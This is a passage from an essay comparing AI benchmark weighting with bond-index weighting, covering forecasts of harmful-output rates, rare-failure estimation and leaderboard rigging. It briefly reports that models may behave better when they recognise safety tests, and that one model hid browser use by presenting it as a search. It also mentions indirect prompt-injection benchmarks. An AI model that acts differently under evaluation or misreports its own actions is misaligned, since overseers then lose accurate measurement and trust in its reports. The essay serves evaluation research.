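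The two datasets with the lowest scores, BIPIA and ILION-Bench, are small and supply only 4.3% of the samples. Goehausen and Sousa classify both as tests of indirect attacks, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. Their paper opens with this danger. The cap of 1,000 samples per dataset works like the issuer caps on bond indices, but it didn't give these small datasets much influence.

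### Failure rates on realistic traffic

Most of these benchmarks use prompts written or chosen because they were likely to make models misbehave, so their scores don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI estimates this before releasing a model. They take recent ChatGPT conversations, delete the old model's last response and have the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they test the estimates by running the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

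The table gives the nine kinds of harmful content that Challenging Prompts also covers. The last three columns are rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
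| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

Extremist responses became more than five times as common between the two models, but this added only 3.8 cases per 100,000 responses, or 1.7% of the earlier total for the nine categories. A 4% fall in sexual content would have offset the increase. The increase would be an even smaller share of a total that also counted misbehaviour other than harmful content. GPT-5.4 made up facts in 322.3 of every 100,000 responses, so an extremist response would have to count 70 times as much as one with made-up facts for the two categories to have equal weight.

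Adding up the categories would also have made the forecast misleading. The forecasts in the table sum to 207.8, 8% below GPT-5.2's total of 225.0, but GPT-5.4's actual total was 274.2, 22% above GPT-5.2's. The error came mainly from harassment and sexual content, the two most common categories. The forecast correctly predicted increases in extremism, hate and sexual content involving minors, but underestimated all three.

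Williams and colleagues tested the simulation on several releases. When the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall, so the simulation is most useful when rates have changed.

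OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search.

Another advantage of realistic conversations is that models seldom take them for tests. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would with real users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the samples from each traditional evaluation.

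However, testing on ordinary traffic brings back the dilution problem. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For rare but severe harms, OpenAI still relies on targeted tests and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It also turns failures it has seen into new tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, it stopped using the model internally, developed such tests, and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use.

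Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried the public WildChat dataset as a substitute. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data, but were still good enough to tell common failures from uncommon ones. Even OpenAI's data leaves out business customers, programmers who use its API or Codex, and conversations with attached files.

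### Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a model answers a million questions a day and each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it will produce about one harmful response a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this example to explain why testers need to measure very small probabilities.

Five small models each received 313 harmful questions, up to 10,000 times per question. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions in a single attempt, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% and reached 64%. Llama looked safer than Qwen with a few hundred attempts per question and less safe after about 1,000, so their ranking depended on the number of attempts. These are old models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

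Asking every question 10,000 times is expensive. Angell and colleagues therefore alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Their estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $k$ is the number of samples, $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of answer $x_i$ under the original and altered models, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

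Suppose the original model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful answer, and the altered one a 1 in 10 chance. If testers take 500 samples from the original, there is a 95% chance that none will be harmful. If they take 500 from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as one-thousandth of a failure. That makes 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. Testers can therefore study dangerous cases far more often than users meet them without exaggerating how common they are. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is of little use to outsiders testing a closed model.

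Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a related problem, which is that a million users will think of worse questions than a thousand testers. They estimate each test question's chance of producing a harmful answer, take the ten most dangerous questions, and extrapolate. If $Q(n)$ is the chance for the most dangerous of $n$ questions, they assume that

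$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the data. Say the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in $10^6$ chance and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in $10^4$ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and it should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in questions. The worst of 100,000 would then have a chance of 1 in $10^{1.78}$, or about 1.7%.

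Jones and colleagues forecast misuse risks for 90,000 questions from a sample of 900, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Such forecasts can warn a developer of a coming problem, but they are too rough to confirm that a model meets a strict limit. The method also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers.

Researchers are still trying to estimate rare failures more accurately and with less computation. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that some methods estimate the probability of very rare failures as exactly zero, which could be mistaken for perfect safety. They propose a way to score these methods that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language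 Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling towards partly written answers that seem to be turning harmful, which avoids building an altered model.

### Waymo's crash rate and its freeway pause

Driverless cars have a longer safety record in real use than chatbots do, and their outcomes are easier to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). This figure is weighted by use because every mile counts equally.

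On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

An injury rate doesn't count incidents in which nobody is hurt. Even if people were hurt, the rate would barely change. If one mile in 10,000 ran past a construction closure, and Waymo's cars had injury crashes there at ten times the human rate, their overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would shrink from 82% to 81.9%.

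The crash rate is the right figure for deciding whether the cars reduce injuries overall, and Waymo's analysis found that they do, by a wide margin. The closures revealed a particular situation that the cars handled badly. A regulator can accept that the cars prevent injuries and still keep them off freeways until Waymo fixes the fault.

The record is weaker for deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles, which is too few to compare death rates precisely.

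### Weighting by use or by severity

The total harm from a model is

$$H = N\sum_i w_i f_i s_i$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $w_i$ the share of kind $i$, $f_i$ the failure rate for that kind and $s_i$ the harm from one failure. If all failures are about equally harmful, $s_i$ is a constant, and total harm is proportional to the number of conversations times the use-weighted failure rate. This is the best argument for weighting by use. It works well for wrong answers about polling hours, say, because one such error does about as much damage as another.

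Weighting by use isn't enough to estimate total harm when some errors are far worse than others. The estimate also needs severity weights, and people may disagree about those. Suppose model A is the one from the dilution example, with about 100 ordinary failures and 200 high-risk ones per million conversations, and model B has about 2,100 ordinary failures and 160 high-risk ones. A does less harm if a high-risk failure counts as 10 ordinary ones (2,100 points to B's 3,700), but B does less if it counts as 100 (18,100 points to A's 20,100). The models tie at a weight of 50, and no experiment can establish whether helping a would-be poisoner is more or less than 50 times as bad as inventing a court case.

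Some harms can be weighted by their cost in dollars. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized service with 3.6 million queries a year. They assume that 1% of queries try to get around the model's safeguards, that 0.6% of those succeed, and that 0.2% of the successes lead to legal action, at an average cost of $31,591 per case. This comes to about 0.4 cases and $14,000 a year. With damages of $2.9 million per case, at the high end of their range, the annual cost would be over $1 million. The size of the damages affects the cost here far more than any likely improvement in the failure rate would.

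They also tried severity weighting on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. Experts converted a clinical scale with four levels of urgency into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for OpenAI's model, because it had 46,200 such conversations a month and Anthropic's had 2,300. Per conversation, the burden was about a third lower for OpenAI's model.

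As with the chatbots' errors on voting questions, the total shows where a fix would help the most people, and the figure per conversation is the right one for choosing a chatbot. Neither figure measures how many teenagers came to harm. An AI evaluator marked the responses, and its marks exactly matched an expert's on 77% of the 30 items compared.

Severity weighting also increases random error, because the score depends mostly on a few rare failures. A random sample of 10,000 conversations with model A would contain, on average, about one ordinary failure and two high-risk ones. If each high-risk failure has a weight of 100, the expected score is about 201. But about one sample in seven would have no high-risk failures and score close to zero, and about one in seven would have at least four and score 400 or more.

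The remedy is to test the high-risk group separately. With 1,000 high-risk conversations, the testers would measure the 20% failure rate to within about 2.5 points, and could then multiply it by the group's real share of use. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for future versions of OpenAI's simulation. Testing the group separately doesn't help with choosing the weights.

### A separate limit for each harm

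Developers can avoid trading one harm against another by setting a maximum failure rate for each and requiring a model to stay within all of them. Engineers already do this for safety equipment. Yu and colleagues cite Safety Integrity Levels, which set target probabilities of dangerous failure. With a 1% limit on failures in high-risk conversations, the model in the dilution example would fail the test regardless of how much ordinary traffic it handled.

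However, separate limits need much larger tests. If a model has no failures on $n$ independent prompts, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per hazard, so a model with a perfect result on one hazard could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%, three times the limit for an Excellent grade. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

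Good models can also fail by chance. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.05% on each of the 12 hazards, half the limit. It would almost always get an Excellent overall, because it would have about six failures and the grade allows 12. But the limit for a single hazard is one failure in 1,000 prompts, and the model would exceed it on at least one hazard about 68% of the time. With 10,000 prompts per hazard, that would drop to about 15%. Errors in marking make this worse. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error their largest source of uncertainty, and an evaluator that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would use up the whole allowance.

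Choosing the limits still requires judging how severe each harm is. AILuminate sets the same 0.1% limit for defamation and weapons of mass destruction, and many people would want a stricter limit for weapons. A limit on the rate also allows more harm as use grows. If ten times as many people ask about weapons, a model that stays within the limit may still help ten times as many of them. For the worst harms, it may make more sense to limit the expected number of failures per year, so that the permitted rate falls as the number of dangerous requests rises.

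## Whether those being measured can shift the weights

The hyperscalers nearly doubled their share of the bond index by borrowing to build data centres, and the extra weight was a by-product. An index gives companies a reason to borrow only if the money tracking it makes borrowing cheaper or easier. AI developers usually can't change a benchmark's weights, though some scoring methods let them.

### Whether index funds encourage borrowing

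The BIS's *The implications of passive investing for securities markets* (2018) warns that index funds could encourage companies to take on more debt, because the funds' growth adds to demand for the largest issuers' bonds. The funds also can't sell a company's bonds to protest its decisions, so its managers may feel less pressure to be careful. The BIS supports this with its regression of index weight on debt, but the regression doesn't test whether the funds' buying led anyone to borrow.

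Dathan and Davydenko (2018), in *Debt Issuance in the Era of Passive Investment*, tested this using the minimum size a bond must have to enter an index. In their model, ordinary investors disagree about how risky a company is, so a company that wants to borrow more has to offer a higher rate to attract those who think it is riskier. Index funds buy at any rate, but only if the bond is large enough to enter the index.

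Suppose a company pays 0.5 percentage points over the government rate for each $100 million it borrows from ordinary investors. On a $240 million bond sold entirely to them, the premium is 1.2 points, or $2.88 million a year. If the index minimum is $250 million and index funds will buy $50 million, a $250 million bond needs only $200 million from ordinary investors. The premium then drops to 1 point, or $2.5 million a year, even though the company borrows $10 million more.

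Dathan and Davydenko found this pattern in 16,856 American corporate bonds issued between 1990 and 2017. Many were exactly the minimum size for the index, and few were slightly smaller. Companies like round numbers anyway, so changes in the minimum are better evidence than the clustering itself. When Bloomberg raised its minimum from $250 million to $300 million in April 2017, companies with investment-grade ratings almost stopped issuing $250 million bonds. Across several such increases, these companies issued larger bonds, but fewer of them issued any. The 2018 draft of the paper also linked index funds to lower interest rates. The abstract of the published version, *Debt Issuance in the Era of Passive Investment*, keeps the findings on bond size but doesn't mention rates.

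Bretscher, Schmid and Ye (2024), in *Passive Demand and Active Supply*, provide better evidence on rates. Many index funds hold only bonds within a set range of remaining life, and the funds for bonds with five to ten years left have more money than the funds for longer ones. When a bond's remaining life drops below ten years, the longer-term funds sell it and the larger five-to-ten-year funds buy it, although nothing about the company has changed. Across this and two similar cutoffs, index funds' ownership of a bond rose by an average of 0.4 percentage points, compared with a typical level of 5.5%. The bond's premium over government rates fell by about 0.03 percentage points and began to recover only after five months.

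The companies then paid lower rates on new bonds, issued more of them and reduced their bank loans. Most kept the money as cash or paid it out to shareholders, but companies that were short of funding invested more. Nothing similar happened at companies whose bonds passed a cutoff without index funds buying them, which is good evidence that the funds' demand caused the changes. Bond indices don't count bank loans, so a company that replaces a loan with a bond gains index weight without owing more.

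Ye estimates, according to the investment research institute Inquire Europe, that when index funds' share of all a company's bonds rises by one percentage point, the company pays about 0.2 percentage points less on new bonds. When their share of a single bond rises by the same amount, the saving is about 0.015 points. On a new $1 billion issue, the first saving is about $2 million a year and the second about $150,000.

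Governments may respond to index inclusion too. *Benchmark Index Inclusion and Sovereign Risk* (Meng, 2025) found that adding an emerging country's debt to an index made the country's bond prices less sensitive to changes in its underlying risk and encouraged its government to borrow. This weakens Frankel's defence of market-value weighting, which relies on prices to penalize heavy borrowers.

Joining a stock index can also lead companies to borrow. HKUST (2026) studied nearly 200 cases in 21 countries and found that companies issued more debt after joining, while their share issuance hardly changed. The researchers think the index made the companies more visible to lenders. Stock indices don't weight companies by debt, so borrowing didn't directly increase these companies' weights.

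### What limits a borrower

A company gains much more from entering an index than from increasing its weight in it. A fund that follows market-value weights owns the same fraction of every borrower's bonds, however large the borrower is. In the three-firm example, the fund with $1 billion owned 1% of firm A's bonds. After A borrowed another $40 billion, the fund owned 0.71% of A's larger debt. The fund supplied $114 million of the $40 billion, and A had to raise the rest elsewhere.

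If index funds own 5.5% of each company's bonds, a small company in a large index can expect them to supply about $5.5 million of every extra $100 million it borrows. But when a bond reaches the index's minimum size, their share of it rises from zero to 5.5%. This may be why the clearest evidence that companies respond to index rules comes from this size threshold. The 5.5% excludes active managers who stay close to the index, a practice the BIS describes as common among emerging-market bond funds.

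The other lenders can refuse to lend. The banks that underwrite a new bond collect orders before they set the interest rate, and if orders are weak they have to raise the rate or shrink the issue. Moretti (2025) models government bonds whose price depends on both the quantity sold and the risk of default, so a government that sells too many gets less for each one. Investors can also bet against a bond by borrowing and selling it. Bretscher and colleagues found that when this was easier, index funds' buying raised the price by less and the price returned to normal sooner.

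A company that borrows heavily can also lose its investment-grade rating. The BIS points out that as more money tracks an investment-grade index, a downgrade forces more selling. The growth of index funds therefore increases the penalty for leaving the index as well as the reward for joining it.

More borrowing isn't necessarily reckless. The BIS credits a set of Asian local-currency indices, and the funds that tracked them, with making the region's bonds easier to trade and attracting foreign investors. Some borrowers may have issued more because they could finally borrow on reasonable terms.

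### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

Benchmark designers usually fix the weights before anyone takes the test, so a developer raises the pooled score most by improving on the tasks with the most weight. On the benchmark with 900 arithmetic and 100 law items, a ten-point gain in arithmetic adds nine points to the pooled score, while the same gain in law adds one. But arithmetic keeps 90% of the weight however well the model does.

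In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of benchmark tasks that a developer would have to include in a model's training to put that model first on the leaderboard. They call this number the leaderboard's robustness for that model. They assume that the training gives the model a perfect score on those tasks and changes no other score.

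When the leaderboard uses a plain average, the answer is the smallest $k$ for which

$$G_{(1)} + G_{(2)} + \dots + G_{(k)} \ge m\Delta$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks, $\Delta$ is how far the model's average is behind the leader's, and $G_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th largest gain available on a single task. Suppose a model averages 60 on ten tasks and the leader averages 70. The model needs 100 more points in total. If its two worst scores are 20 and 40, perfect scores on those tasks add 80 and 60 points, so training on two tasks is enough.

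They compared the average with three other rules. The median uses the middle score. Mean win rate averages, across tasks, the share of models that a model matches or beats. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it matches or beats every rival on at least half the tasks. They used the results of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and of 4,507 models on BBH's 24 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that the median model's developer would need.

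| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BBH, all models | BBH, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 11% | 54% | 38% |
| Median | 40% | 17% | 50% | 42% |
| Pairwise majority | 51% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 37% | 92% | 75% |

Mean win rate is the hardest to rig because a huge gain on one task only moves the model past its rivals on that task and can't make up for losses on others.

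The risk is greatest for models already near the top, since they have the smallest gap to close. The top quarter on MMLU is only six models, so its figures are rough, but BBH shows the same pattern with over a thousand. But only 3 of the 22 models could lead MMLU on a plain average after training on five subjects or fewer, and one of them was already leading. On mean win rate, only the existing leader could.

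Equal-category weighting makes small subjects easy to rig. On MMLU, one memorised algebra answer would add 15 times as much to the average as one memorised law answer, because law has 15 times as many questions. With item-count weighting, they would add the same amount. When Gordienko and colleagues minimised the number of questions instead of subjects, the median model needed only 16% of MMLU's questions to lead under the plain average. They caution that the number of questions doesn't measure the cost of training.

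Mean win rate has a different weakness because a model's result depends on which other models are included. Suppose models X and Y tie by winning one task each. X's developer then enters a slightly weaker copy that finishes just behind X on both tasks. X now has three head-to-head wins and Y has two, although neither model has changed. Stanford's HELM Capabilities leaderboard used average scores in 2025 partly because win rates depend on the set of models.

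Finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty offers little protection in practice. Gordienko and colleagues ran their whole analysis, including all 4,507 models, on a laptop in about two hours.

Their calculations show what a developer could do and are not evidence that any developer has done it. Real cheating would probably be less effective than calculated, because training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may harm other abilities.

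### Real improvement and training on the test

A developer who works on the most heavily weighted tasks isn't necessarily cheating. Suppose two developers each raise a model's score on such a task from 60% to 80%, and the benchmark counts both gains equally. On new questions of the same kind, one model scores 79% and the other 62%. The first model has learned the skill, while the second has mostly learned the answers to the benchmark's questions.

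Similarly, firm A's index weight rises by the same amount whether it spends the borrowed $40 billion on covering losses or on a profitable factory. A bond investor can find out which from A's accounts. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of the leading closed models, so they need to test them with new or secret questions.

Some cases lie in between. A developer may train a model on the style and subject of a test without using any of its questions. The model may then do better on new questions of that type but no better at the work the test is meant to represent. Even real improvement can make the total misleading if the weights are wrong. A developer who spends a year on arithmetic because it has 90% of the weight may produce a model that is much better at arithmetic but no more useful to a lawyer.

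### Weights that depend on what developers publish

Some composite scores do let developers change the weights. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* weights each benchmark by

$$w_b = \text{discrimination}_b \times \text{coverage}_b \times \text{recency}_b$$

Discrimination is how widely the scores of the ten best recent models differ on the benchmark. Coverage is the share of models from the past 12 months that have a score on it, and recency is how new those models are. The scores come from public reports, many of them written by the models' developers.

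Suppose 20 of 100 recent models have a score on some benchmark, and a developer then releases ten versions of a new model and publishes a result on that benchmark for each. Coverage rises from 20% to 30/110, or 27%, which increases the benchmark's weight by about a third if nothing else changes. The developer can also leave out a benchmark on which its models do badly. The method ignores missing results, so the models aren't penalized, and the benchmark's coverage falls for everyone. By contrast, a company that wants to add $100 million to its weight in a bond index has to find someone willing to lend it that much.

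These weights have little effect on the overall ranking, but they can change which model comes first. In the paper's ranking for IT management, the top two models swap places when coverage is added to a formula that used only discrimination. The paper gives no evidence that any developer has published scores to change the weights, and most developers probably report a benchmark because their customers and competitors look at it.

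Developers have plenty of room to choose which scores to publish, though. Lin and Lin found that published scores filled only 10.3% of their table, or about 15 of the 148 benchmarks per model on average. Some gaps have innocent explanations, since a model may be older than the benchmark or unable to attempt it. In their table of results from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, 64.2% of the cells were filled.

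### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that started in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, so the kinds of prompt that visitors enter most often have the most weight.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

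Choosing the best of many results exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating is typically off by a little over 6 points by chance. The luckiest of 27 identical versions would on average look about 13 points better than it is. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, gave a similar figure in its reply, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. An advantage due to luck does disappear, but if the versions really differ, the winner is better at pleasing Arena's voters, and that advantage lasts.

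Companies with many popular models also collect more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer can learn from such data what visitors ask and which answers they prefer. In an experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment also doesn't show that OpenAI or Google trained on the data in this way.

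Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, against the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The paper's figure, 8.9%, covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

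Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every result and to cap the number of private versions a developer can test, for example at three at a time. Arena instead planned to state publicly that every developer may test several versions, and to mark which models it has retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would correct a score that was high by luck, but the plan doesn't address the difference in data between developers.

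### Money and training effort

AI developers probably direct training effort to tasks that carry more weight in a benchmark score, much as money in bond markets flows to heavy borrowers. The evidence for bonds is more direct, because Bretscher and colleagues observed companies issuing more after index funds bought their bonds. The studies of fixed AI benchmarks don't record how developers divide their effort, so the link between weight and effort is an inference from developers' incentives.

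Training effort can also reduce a task's influence. Suppose a composite gives 75% to coding and 25% to law, and models' scores on the two are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Coding's effective weight, meaning its share of the variance in composite scores, is 90%. If every developer then works on coding until the standard deviation of coding scores falls to 2 points, its effective weight drops to 26%, although its nominal weight is still 75%. In a bond index, by contrast, a company that issues more bonds keeps the extra weight unless their price falls.

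Chatbot Arena is closer to the bond market. It shows visitors the best models more often to give them better answers, so a developer with a high rating receives more data that it could use to raise the rating further. Singh and colleagues measured the unequal shares of data directly, but their evidence that the extra data can raise a rating comes from their ArenaHard experiment. A bond index fund invests in proportion to debt, so it owns the same fraction of a heavy borrower's bonds as of a light borrower's, whereas Arena's sampling can give a leading model several times as many votes as a weaker one.
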